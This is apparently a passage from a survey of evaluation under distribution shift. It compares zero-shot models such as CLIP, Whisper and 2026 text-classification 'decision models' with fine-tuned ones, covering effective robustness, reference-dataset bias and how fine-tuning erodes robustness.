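The best-known of the new sets is ImageNetV2, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* to test whether years of reuse had led to overfitting on the original test set. They followed ImageNet's process as closely as they could, starting with photographs from about the same period on Flickr, ImageNet's source. Paid workers viewed grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. The grids included some original ImageNet images, so Recht and colleagues could measure how often workers selected those. They then chose 10 new images per class with similar selection rates, for a total of 10,000.

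Recht and colleagues tested existing ImageNet models on new test images, and every model did worse than on the original ones, usually by 11 to 14 points. Sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point, so chance can't explain the drop. Reuse of the original test set doesn't seem to explain it either. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the original images, so they should have dropped the most if tuning were the cause. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better ones dropped slightly less. AlexNet, from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, while PNASNet, the best model on the original set, went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues acknowledged that reuse could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount.

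Their preferred explanation is that the new images are slightly harder. They made another test set from the same pool of candidates, using the 10 pictures per class that workers had picked most often, and models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on it than on the original. Both new test sets contained only correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet average accuracy differed between them by about 14 points. A drop on a new test set is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the quirks of the old one. Checking whether some models drop less than others is more informative.

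### Effective robustness

Simply ranking models by their accuracy on the new set would not answer that, because models that are better in general are better there too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new set, but it has lost 14 points and the first only 5. Their measure, effective robustness, compares each model with what the fitted line predicts for it:

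$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)), \qquad \beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b)$$

Here acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the original test set and acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β is the line, with slope *w* and intercept *b*. Expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. A typical model has an effective robustness of about zero.

CLIP scored 76.2% zero-shot on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2, a drop of about 6 points, compared with about 12 for a typical ImageNet classifier. Recht and colleagues predict ImageNetV2 accuracy as 1.11 times ImageNet accuracy minus 20.2 points. That gives 64.4% for a model at 76.2%, so CLIP's effective robustness is about 5.7 points. Their line is in raw accuracies, which is close enough over this range. A logit line drawn through AlexNet and PNASNet alone predicts 64.1%, so the choice of scale matters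 little here.

This was a large difference by the standards of the time. Taori and colleagues had found that most techniques for making models more robust did not improve robustness on natural photographs. The main exception was training on far more data than ImageNet contains, but this added only about one or two points, and for some models it added nothing.

The two drops are not a reliable measurement of bias, because CLIP and the ImageNet classifiers differ in important ways besides CLIP never having trained on ImageNet. If that were the only relevant difference, CLIP's 6-point drop might show how much harder the new images are, and the other 6 points of a typical model's drop would then come from having trained on ImageNet.

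### CLIP on seven shifted test sets

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on ImageNetV2 and six other sets. The table compares it with Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a Google model that was one of the strongest ImageNet classifiers of the period and was trained on 300 million additional images. For the two video sets, each figure is the average of the accuracy on single frames and the accuracy on the worst frame in a short clip.

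| Test set | Contents | Noisy Student | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | The original test images | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs collected by ImageNet's method | 80.2% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 84.9% | 77.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 74.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in varied scenes | 68.5% | 72.3% |
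| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 47.6% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames, in 30 broad classes | 85.1% | 92.3% |
| YouTube-BB | Video frames, in 24 broad classes | 65.6% | 91.9% |

CLIP scored 12 points lower than Noisy Student on ImageNet but averaged 79.0% over the seven shifted sets, compared with Noisy Student's 72.4%. Radford and colleagues reported that zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on the shifted sets (the robustness gap).

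Some of CLIP's advantage comes from its flexible class names, which have nothing to do with ImageNet's quirks. The two video sets use broader classes than ImageNet does, and an ImageNet classifier can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To detect a person in YouTube-BB, evaluators had to combine its scores for "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver", while CLIP could use the word "person". Radford and colleagues found that writing new class names for each dataset added 5 points to CLIP's average effective robustness, mostly on a few datasets. Without the video sets, CLIP's lead over Noisy Student falls from 6.6 points to 2.6, which is still striking for a model so far behind on ImageNet.

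ImageNet-A is also a doubtful test, because the way its images were chosen favoured CLIP. Its makers kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got wrong, and similar networks tend to get the same ones wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower ImageNet accuracy than the ResNet-50 did little better than chance on this set. CLIP was trained on other data, so it was less likely to share the ResNet-50's mistakes.

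CLIP was also pre-trained on larger and more varied data than the ImageNet classifiers. Comparing finished models can't separate the effect of those data from the effect of never training on ImageNet, which requires experiments that change one of them at a time.

### The choice of reference dataset

More fundamentally, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that effective robustness treats ImageNet accuracy as a neutral measure of how good a model is. Models trained on ImageNet have an advantage on it that CLIP lacks, so CLIP's score understates its ability relative to theirs. The line therefore predicts too low an accuracy for CLIP on the shifted set, and CLIP looks robust when it beats that prediction.

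In a hypothetical example, two equally able models are trained on different sources, one on ImageNet and the other on pictures from the web. Each scores 6 points higher on test images from its own source, and they score the same on a third test set.

| Model | ImageNet test | Web test | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 76% | 70% | 64% |
| Trained on web pictures | 70% | 76% | 64% |

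ImageNet-trained models lose 12 points between ImageNet and the new set. If the web-trained model also lost 12 points, it would score 58% on the new set. It scores 64%, so it appears to have 6 points of effective robustness. But when the web test is the reference, the same reasoning makes the ImageNet-trained model appear 6 points more robust, even though both models do equally well on the new images.

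Shi and colleagues found this reversal in real models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models they had trained on 15 million captioned Flickr photographs from the YFCC collection. They built a YFCC test set with ImageNet's classes by automatically matching captions to class names. When they used ImageNet accuracy to predict accuracy on ImageNetV2, most YFCC models did better than the trend for ImageNet models predicted. When they used YFCC accuracy instead, most ImageNet models did better than the trend for YFCC models predicted.

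Their solution is to predict accuracy on the shifted set from both references at once. With *x* for ImageNet accuracy and *y* for accuracy on the second reference set, the prediction is

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

and effective robustness is again the actual accuracy minus the predicted one. The line has become a plane, which they fitted to models trained on either dataset and on mixtures of the two. They repeated the analysis with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, in place of YFCC. The table gives average effective robustness in points over four shifted sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet.

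| Comparison | Models | ImageNet as only reference | Both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | Trained on ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| | Trained on YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | Trained on ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| | Trained on LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

Using both references also made the predictions much more accurate. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variance in ImageNet-R accuracy, and the two references together explained 98%. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more robust than ordinary image classifiers.

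That conclusion is probably a little too strong. Applying the fitted plane to publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION reduced average effective robustness from 22.6 points to 1.3, but 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The method also requires a test set drawn from the training data, so it could not be applied to OpenAI's own CLIP models, whose training data is private.

A second reference can also hide a real advantage. Suppose the web-trained model in the invented example scored 67% on the new set instead of 64%. Adding a quarter of the ImageNet score to three-quarters of the web score and subtracting 7.5 points would then predict both models' results exactly, so neither would seem more robust. The gap between a model's two reference scores indicates what it was trained on, so the regression can attribute a real difference between the groups to that gap. The models trained on mixtures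 limit this problem, because the same plane has to fit them too, but they may not remove it.

Shi and colleagues show that "robust" is a poor description of CLIP, because its advantage depends on which dataset serves as the reference. This objection matters less for the question of bias, because the home advantage they identify is the bias that critics of fine-tuned evaluation complain about. In the invented example, the ImageNet score overstates performance on the new set by 12 points for the model trained on ImageNet and by 6 for the other, so the zero-shot score is the better guide even though the zero-shot model is no better. The web-trained model's score on the web test is just as inflated as the ImageNet-trained model's score on ImageNet.

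### Question answering

The pattern also appears in question answering. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested more than 350 language models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and on 15 other datasets, with questions about material such as Amazon reviews, news articles, film plots and school textbooks. All the models except the zero-shot ones had learned from SQuAD examples, either through training or from a few in the prompt.

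Fine-tuned models again fell along one trend, regardless of their size, their architecture, or the use of methods designed to improve robustness. Zero-shot models and models with examples in the prompt were well above it. The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best model that used prompt examples, but the two did about equally well on the other 15 datasets. Awadalla and colleagues also fine-tuned some GPT models on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD examples, and effective robustness fell as the number of examples rose.

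Shi and colleagues' objection also applies here, because the fine-tuned models were trained on SQuAD. The objection doesn't affect the comparison of the two best models, which uses only their raw scores.

Awadalla and colleagues had good reason to average over as many as 15 datasets. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one shifted test set also does so on others. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, on the natural language inference datasets SNLI or MNLI, and tested them repeatedly during training on seven other inference sets. At each point they predicted the score on every shifted set from the score on the original one, then took the difference between the actual and predicted scores, which is the same measure as effective robustness. They then correlated these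 differences between pairs of test sets.

Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. Results on two test sets could be strongly positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and larger models were no more consistent. One OPT model trained on SNLI averaged 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The study covered only fine-tuned models on one task, with at most 128 training examples, so the result may not carry over to zero-shot image classifiers. Still, it means that CLIP's 6 points on ImageNetV2 should not count as a measurement of general robustness.

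### Speech recognition

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) tests Whisper zero-shot. Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. Transcription isn't classification, but the paper compares two models with matching word error rates on the original test set, which makes the comparison unusually clean. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

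Whisper and Meta's wav2vec 2.0 both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings. Wav2vec 2.0 had been fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. On 13 other test sets, its error rate averaged 29.3%, compared with 12.8% for Whisper.

| Test set | wav2vec 2.0, trained on LibriSpeech | Whisper, zero-shot | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% | 0% |
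| LibriSpeech, other | 6.2% | 5.2% | 16% |
| TED talks (Tedlium) | 10.5% | 4.0% | 62% |
| Common Voice | 29.9% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Telephone calls (CallHome) | 34.8% | 17.6% | 49% |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8% | 25.5% | 61% |

The reduction averaged 55% over the 13 sets. It was smallest on the "other" part of LibriSpeech, which contains harder recordings from the same source. We would expect this if wav2vec 2.0 had learned a lot that was true only of LibriSpeech. Even the smallest Whisper model, which had an error rate of 6.7% on LibriSpeech, roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on the other datasets.

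One weakness of the procedure is that its scoring could favour Whisper. Error rates count harmless differences in formatting as mistakes, and a zero-shot model has never seen how a given dataset writes its transcripts. OpenAI's researchers therefore wrote a program to standardise the text before scoring, and refined it by looking for places where the usual scoring penalised Whisper unfairly. They applied it to both models, but warn that it could be overfitted to Whisper's style. Formatting seems unlikely to account for more than half of the errors across 13 datasets, though it could account for some.

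Zero-shot Whisper did worse than the best fine-tuned model on VoxPopuli, a multilingual set with a large training split. Its error rate was 13.6%, compared with 8.1% for the fine-tuned model. A later review, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), describes Whisper's zero-shot results as often competitive with those of systems fine-tuned on the same benchmark.

### Comparisons with people

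The Whisper paper used these results to explain why models that matched or beat a person on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as that person on other recordings. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clean test set, compared with 5.8% for human transcribers, and its developers suspected little room for improvement remained. By 2021 the best error rate was 1.4%.

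*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* attributes this to a difference in preparation. People usually take such a test with little or no practice on the dataset, so their score measures how well they handle unfamiliar material. A fine-tuned model has been trained on thousands of examples from the same source, so its score on the same test measures how well it handles familiar material. Linzen had made a similar criticism of language benchmarks. If this explanation is right, a zero-shot model should perform more like a person, and the best Whisper models roughly matched a human transcriber both on LibriSpeech and on other datasets. However, the comparison included only one person, so it is weak evidence about people in general.

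Radford and colleagues had earlier tested how well CLIP and five people could name the breed in the same 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs, choosing from 37 breeds. The people could answer "I don't know" but could not search the internet.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, no examples | 53.7% |
| People, one example per breed | 75.7% |
| People, two examples per breed | 75.7% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 93.5% |

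Neither CLIP nor the five people had trained on the dataset, which removes the unfairness that Linzen described, but the test was still unequal. CLIP had learned from 400 million captioned images, many of which presumably named the breed of a pet, while someone who has never heard of a breed can only guess from its name. Seeing a single photograph of each breed raised human accuracy by 22 points, and nearly all of the improvement came on pictures people had been unsure about. Much of what they had lacked, then, was knowledge of what the names referred to, which they gained from one example. CLIP's 93.5% shows that it knew more about breeds than these five people did, but not that it was better at learning to recognise them. CLIP's linear probes had needed about four examples per class just to match its zero-shot classifier.

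### Zero-shot language models and fine-tuned text classifiers

The newest evidence comes from text classification, where zero-shot models can now compete with fine-tuned ones. Much of it concerns "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. Several companies released such models in September and October 2026.

In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) compared three decision models and two general language models with two smaller emotion-recognition models, tabularisai and XLM-EMO. The task was to decide whether a social-media post expresses joy, sadness, anger or fear. They fine-tuned the smaller models separately on each of 10 datasets, which covered five languages, and tested every resulting model on all 10. They left out two datasets for XLM-EMO because it had already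 trained on that material. Scores are macro-F1, which gives each emotion equal weight, on a scale of 0 to 100. TypeSafe AI's Jev was narrowly the best decision model.

| | tabularisai, 10 test sets | XLM-EMO, 8 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the test dataset | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned on another of the datasets | 55.3 | 59.6 |
| Public version, no further training | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Jev, zero-shot, on the same test sets | 70.8 | 67.9 |

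The difference between the first two rows, 16 points for tabularisai and 9 for XLM-EMO, estimates the average bias of the fine-tuned scores. Fine-tuned tabularisai and Jev look about equally good on the usual test, but Jev is 15 points better on datasets that neither has trained on.

Some of the 16 points come from differences in language rather than from annotators' habits and similar factors. On average, tabularisai did 4 points better after training on a dataset in the same language as the test. But the best dataset to train on was often the same collection in another language, so similar sources and labelling rules seem to matter more than a shared language. XLM-EMO did slightly worse after training on a different emotion dataset than with no further training.

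Results on individual test sets differ widely from the averages. The three best zero-shot systems beat the fine-tuned models by 13 to 16 points on BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, but lost by 17 to 22 points on GoEmotions, which has by far the most training examples. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset, Jev could score anywhere from 22 points below to 20 points above a tabularisai model fine-tuned on that dataset. Jev's scores range from 48.6 to 84.7, with a standard deviation of about 14 points, close to CLIP's 17.

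Most other comparisons test the fine-tuned model only on data from the dataset it was trained on. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, took 24 papers from leading language-processing conferences and replaced each paper's model with zero-shot Jev, keeping the paper's test examples and scoring. Jev matched or beat the original method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on only 4 of the 38 where the original method had trained on the paper's own labels, and on all 8 where it had not. These results confirm that training on a dataset's labels is a large advantage on that dataset, but they don't show which model would do better on new data.

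Šuppa and Kopčan examined the 34 test sets on which Jev fell short and attributed the shortfall on 18 of them mainly to annotation conventions that the label names do not reveal. In one hate-speech dataset, the label "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. A model that learns this rule from the training split will score higher on that test set, but the rule will not help it on a dataset whose annotators used the words in their ordinary sense.

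This explanation has only modest support so far. A language model drafted the list of causes, and one of the researchers checked it. When the researchers added the conventions to Jev's instructions, scores rose by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 points when they completely rewrote the questions using labelled examples.

Other studies are consistent with this, though. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that zero-shot language models mostly equalled or beat a fine-tuned model at judging sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most of them at identifying genre and topic, where the labels follow detailed guidelines. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026), a fine-tuned model scored 0.62 in macro-F1 at classifying how Reddit users respond to misinformation, compared with 0.50 for the best zero-shot model.

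Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, measured how many labelled examples a fine-tuned classifier needs to overtake Jev. On hate speech, 100 to 250 were enough. On CLINC150, a set of digital assistant requests with self-explanatory labels, the classifier never clearly overtook Jev, even with the full training set. Hate speech classifiers are also known to transfer badly between datasets, which *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) attributes to differences in sampling, platforms, target groups and definitions. Since each dataset has its own definition of hate speech, it makes sense that a few hundred labels help so much and that the benefit doesn't carry over to other datasets.

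Zero-shot models are less sensitive than fine-tuned ones to only some kinds of shift. Iqbal and colleagues also changed how common each class was in the test data and checked whether the models' stated confidence still matched their accuracy. The match held up no better for Jev than for the fine-tuned classifier, and it held up somewhat worse on financial news.

Models fine-tuned on other datasets sometimes do better than zero-shot models and sometimes worse. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, found zero-shot use preferable to fine-tuning on data from a different domain. But *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) trained a language model on a collection of hate-speech datasets, leaving out one at a time, and the model generally beat the same kind of model used zero-shot on the omitted dataset. This may be because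 it learned from many datasets at once, which made patterns specific to any one of them less useful in training. This agrees with Linzen's view that the problem is training and testing on the same source.

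## Experiments that change how a model is trained

CLIP differed from the ImageNet classifiers of its time in its training images, its use of captions, its training method and its lack of ImageNet labels. To find out which of these differences made it more robust on new test sets, researchers have to change one at a time. They can test a pre-trained model with and without further training on the benchmark's training split, or train several models on the same images with different kinds of labels.

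### CLIP with and without ImageNet's labels

In the simplest such experiment, Radford and colleagues froze CLIP's image encoder, fitted a linear probe to ImageNet's training split, and compared the probe with CLIP's zero-shot classifier. Both classifiers use the same image embeddings and differ only in where their weights come from.

The probe raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, an improvement that had taken the best published models about three years. Yet average accuracy on the seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-R (4.7 points), followed by ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9), and it barely changed on the two video sets. It improved only on ImageNetV2, by 5.8 points, and that set's makers had copied ImageNet's own procedure. Most of what the probe learned therefore helped only with new photographs gathered in ImageNet's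 way.

Accuracy also fell on ImageNet-Sketch, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The results are therefore probably not just due to the probe learning useful fine distinctions, such as between breeds of terrier, that the other sets don't test. That may be part of the explanation for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which have only 200 classes each, and for ObjectNet, which shares only 113 classes with ImageNet.

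The change is also visible in effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what ImageNet performance predicts. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, give the fitted line for ordinary ImageNet models:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{ImageNetV2 accuracy}) = 0.9225\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{ImageNet accuracy}) - 0.4896$$

Zero-shot CLIP scored 5.9 points above this line. The line predicts 75.8% on ImageNetV2 for the probe, which scored 75.9%. By this measure, training one layer on ImageNet's labels was enough to make CLIP perform like an ordinary ImageNet model.

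Radford and colleagues also trained probes on 1, 2, 4, and up to 128 images per class. Effective robustness shrank as the number of images grew, and was mostly gone with the full training split. Their most useful comparison is between the zero-shot classifier and the few-shot probe that matched its ImageNet score, which needed about 16 images per class. The zero-shot classifier was clearly better on the shifted sets. CLIP's unusual pre-training data can't explain the difference, because both used the same encoder and had the same ImageNet score. The probe reached its score partly by learning things that were useful only on ImageNet.

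### Fine-tuning the whole network

Radford and colleagues did not know whether fine-tuning all of CLIP's weights would have the same effect. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) repeated the linear-probe experiment on the same CLIP model, then fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet. They found that fine-tuning the whole network had a worse effect.

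| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% |

Full fine-tuning scored one point higher than the probe on ImageNet but averaged four points lower on the other datasets. That four-point loss is in plain accuracy, so it doesn't depend on the choice of reference dataset. Shi and colleagues criticized effective robustness for depending on that choice.

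The size of the loss depends on settings that hardly affect the ImageNet score. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two runs, while accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8. A developer who chose between the runs by ImageNet score would not see that larger difference, so the fine-tuned score is a poor guide here even for ranking two versions of the same model.

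### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, where "features" are the numbers that an encoder produces for an input.

1. Researchers add a new output layer to a pre-trained encoder. Its weights are random or zero, so its first answers are wrong.
2. Fine-tuning reduces the errors by adjusting the output layer and the encoder at the same time.
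3. The adjustments to the encoder come entirely from the training examples. They change the features of similar inputs, but change those of very different inputs much less.
4. The output layer ends up with weights that suit the changed features. Unfamiliar inputs still have something close to their old features, and the weights no longer suit those.

Kumar and colleagues prove this for small linear networks. In an invented example of the same form, the right answer is 2*a* + 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are two measurements of the input. The pre-trained encoder computes *a* + *b*, which is a perfect feature, and the output layer multiplies it by a weight *v*. In every training example, *b* is 0.

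A linear probe keeps the encoder as it is and learns *v* = 2, which is right for all inputs. Fine-tuning starts from *v* = 0 and changes both *v* and the encoder's weight on *a*. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps the difference between the squares of these two weights constant, in this case at 1, and training stops when their product reaches 2. That happens at *v* ≈ 1.25 and a weight on *a* of about 1.60. The encoder's weight on *b* stays at 1, because *b* never varied in training. The fine-tuned model therefore computes

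$$1.25\,(1.60\,a + b) = 2a + 1.25\,b$$

The fine-tuned model makes no errors on the training data but is wrong whenever *b* is not 0. Stopping early would not help, because *v* climbs from 0 towards 1.25 and the error on *b* is larger at every earlier point. Fitting a linear probe first does help, because fine-tuning then begins at *v* = 2, where there is no error left to correct, and the encoder does not change.

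This suggested the remedy of fitting a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from there. Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing, fine-tuning and this combination on real networks, using six training datasets and ten shifted test sets.

| Procedure | Same source as training | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

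The probe beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted sets. The exceptions were ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, both close copies of the original datasets. The widest gap came from training on sketches and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same objects, where the probe scored 79.7% and the fine-tuned model 55.5%. Kumar and colleagues gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage by choosing its stopping point and learning rate on the shifted test data, but it still averaged 61.3%, against 67.1% for the probe.

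The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence from these scores. On a dataset of animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The features of unfamiliar kinds moved less, as the theory predicts, but the theory predicts a much larger difference. Fitting a probe before fine-tuning reduced the two distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009, which agrees better with the theory.

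Distorted features can't fully explain CLIP's losses either. CLIP's linear probe lost accuracy on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet even though its encoder had not changed. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning from the zero-shot classifier rather than a random output layer, and their model still lost nearly five points on the shifted sets. Feature distortion helps explain why full fine-tuning can lower accuracy on shifted data more than a probe does. The probe's own losses more likely occur because training gives weight to any feature that predicts ImageNet's labels, whether or not that feature predicts them elsewhere.

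Kumar and colleagues' result also depends on the pre-trained features being good and the shift being large. When they used an older and weaker encoder, fine-tuning could do better than the probe on shifted data. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six kinds of training image, such as infographics and quick drawings, and found the opposite order. Linear probes had the lowest out-of-distribution robustness, at 61%, and full fine-tuning had the highest, at 73%.

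### Robustness over the course of fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues tested their models after every epoch of fine-tuning, whereas most experiments test a model only before and after. They mainly tested BiT models, a family of Google image classifiers. Google had pre-trained some of these on JFT, its private collection of 300 million labelled images.

Models trained on ImageNet from random weights never had much effective robustness. Pre-trained models gained it early in fine-tuning, then gradually lost it after it peaked. By the end of fine-tuning, none remained on ImageNetV2, but some remained on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Larger models and larger, more varied pre-training data gave higher peaks. The pattern was the same regardless of the learning rate, the loss function, or whether training changed the whole network or only the last layer.

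Effective robustness can fall while accuracy rises. In these runs, effective robustness declined even though accuracy rose on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Accuracy rose faster on ImageNet, so the ImageNet score increasingly overstated how well the models did on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues' fully fine-tuned CLIP model, by contrast, became less accurate on four of the five shifted sets. Reports that fine-tuning "reduces robustness" can mean either result, but only lower accuracy on shifted data is a reason to avoid the fine-tuned model.

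A model can match CLIP's effective robustness without training on captions and without being strictly zero-shot. Andreassen and colleagues matched JFT's classes to ImageNet's by meaning and tested a JFT-trained BiT model on ImageNet without further training. The model had learned from class labels and had no text encoder. It scored about five points below CLIP on ImageNet but had the same effective robustness. Models partway through fine-tuning also matched CLIP's effective robustness, although they had already trained on ImageNet images.

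These models also got different images right. The standard ImageNet models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images. The best BiT model, stopped at its peak, classified 10% of those correctly, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues found no pattern in the 237 images that BiT got right.

The researchers could not find a way to preserve effective robustness during fine-tuning. They tested whether the model was losing it by forgetting its pre-training. A small network pre-trained on ImageNet fell from 69% to 39% accuracy on ImageNet while learning CIFAR-10. When they mixed ImageNet pictures into the training, the network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet but lost just as much effective robustness. Reusing the old output classes and varying the difficulty of the training examples didn't work either.

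### Prompts learned from examples

Even a very small adaptation can narrow a model. CoOp (Context Optimization) replaces the template words in CLIP's prompts, such as "a photo of a", with a few vectors and trains them on labelled images, while both encoders stay frozen. With four vectors, it trains about 2,000 numbers.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, split the classes of each of 11 datasets in half. They trained CoOp on 16 images per class from one half, then tested it on the other half by giving it the names of those classes. They also tested their own method, CoCoOp, in which a small network computes an extra vector from each image and adds it to the prompt. The table includes LPT, a later method from Ding, Gao and colleagues (2024), who used the same test in *LPT*.

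| Method | Classes used in training | Classes not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |
| LPT | 85.1% | 77.6% |

CoOp's accuracy rose 13 points on the classes it had trained on and fell 11 points on the others. On textures, accuracy on those other classes fell from 59.9% to 41.2%. On ImageNet, where CoOp had 500 classes to learn from, accuracy on the other classes hardly changed.

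CoOp learned something specific to the classes it trained on, which is a different kind of overfitting from the one behind the argument for zero-shot evaluation. Both halves of the classes come from the same dataset, with the same photographers and annotators, so a prompt that had learned only the dataset's style should have done better on both. The comparison also slightly favors zero-shot CLIP because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, its hand-written prompts were intensively tuned on all of the test classes.

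*A Closer Look at Conditional Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaced the image information in CoCoOp with fixed random noise, and accuracy went up on both halves of the classes. This casts doubt on Zhou and colleagues' explanation that CoCoOp did better than CoOp on unused classes because its prompt adapts to each image.

LPT avoids this loss of accuracy. It hides the parts of each training image that CLIP attends to most, so that the prompts can't depend on fine details, and it keeps the overall arrangement of the features close to that of the original CLIP. Ding and colleagues also trained on ImageNet alone, with 16 images per class, and tested on ten other datasets. Average accuracy was 65.2% for zero-shot CLIP, 63.9% for CoOp and 67.3% for LPT. So a little ImageNet training can improve a model even on unrelated datasets, if the method limits how much the training changes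 the model.

### The source of CLIP's robustness

Fine-tuning usually removes CLIP's robustness, but this doesn't explain how CLIP became robust. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) examined five possible causes: the size of the training set, the distribution of its images, training with captions, testing with prompts, and the contrastive loss, which pulls matching image-caption pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

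They ruled out dataset size because Taori and colleagues, among others, had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness.

ImageNet-Captions is a set of images with both captions and class labels, built to isolate the effect of captions. It pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images with the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers wrote, which were recovered by tracing the images back to Flickr. In 94% of cases, the text contains the name of the class. The same image encoder was then trained on these images in two ways, once on the captions by CLIP's method and once on the labels as an ordinary classifier.

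The caption-trained models and the classifier fell on roughly the same line, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Using OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The best model trained on plain captions reached only 31.5% on ImageNet, and the classifier reached 48.7%, so the comparison assumes that the line holds at low accuracies. Apart from that, it is about as clean as such a test can be, because both kinds of model used the same images.

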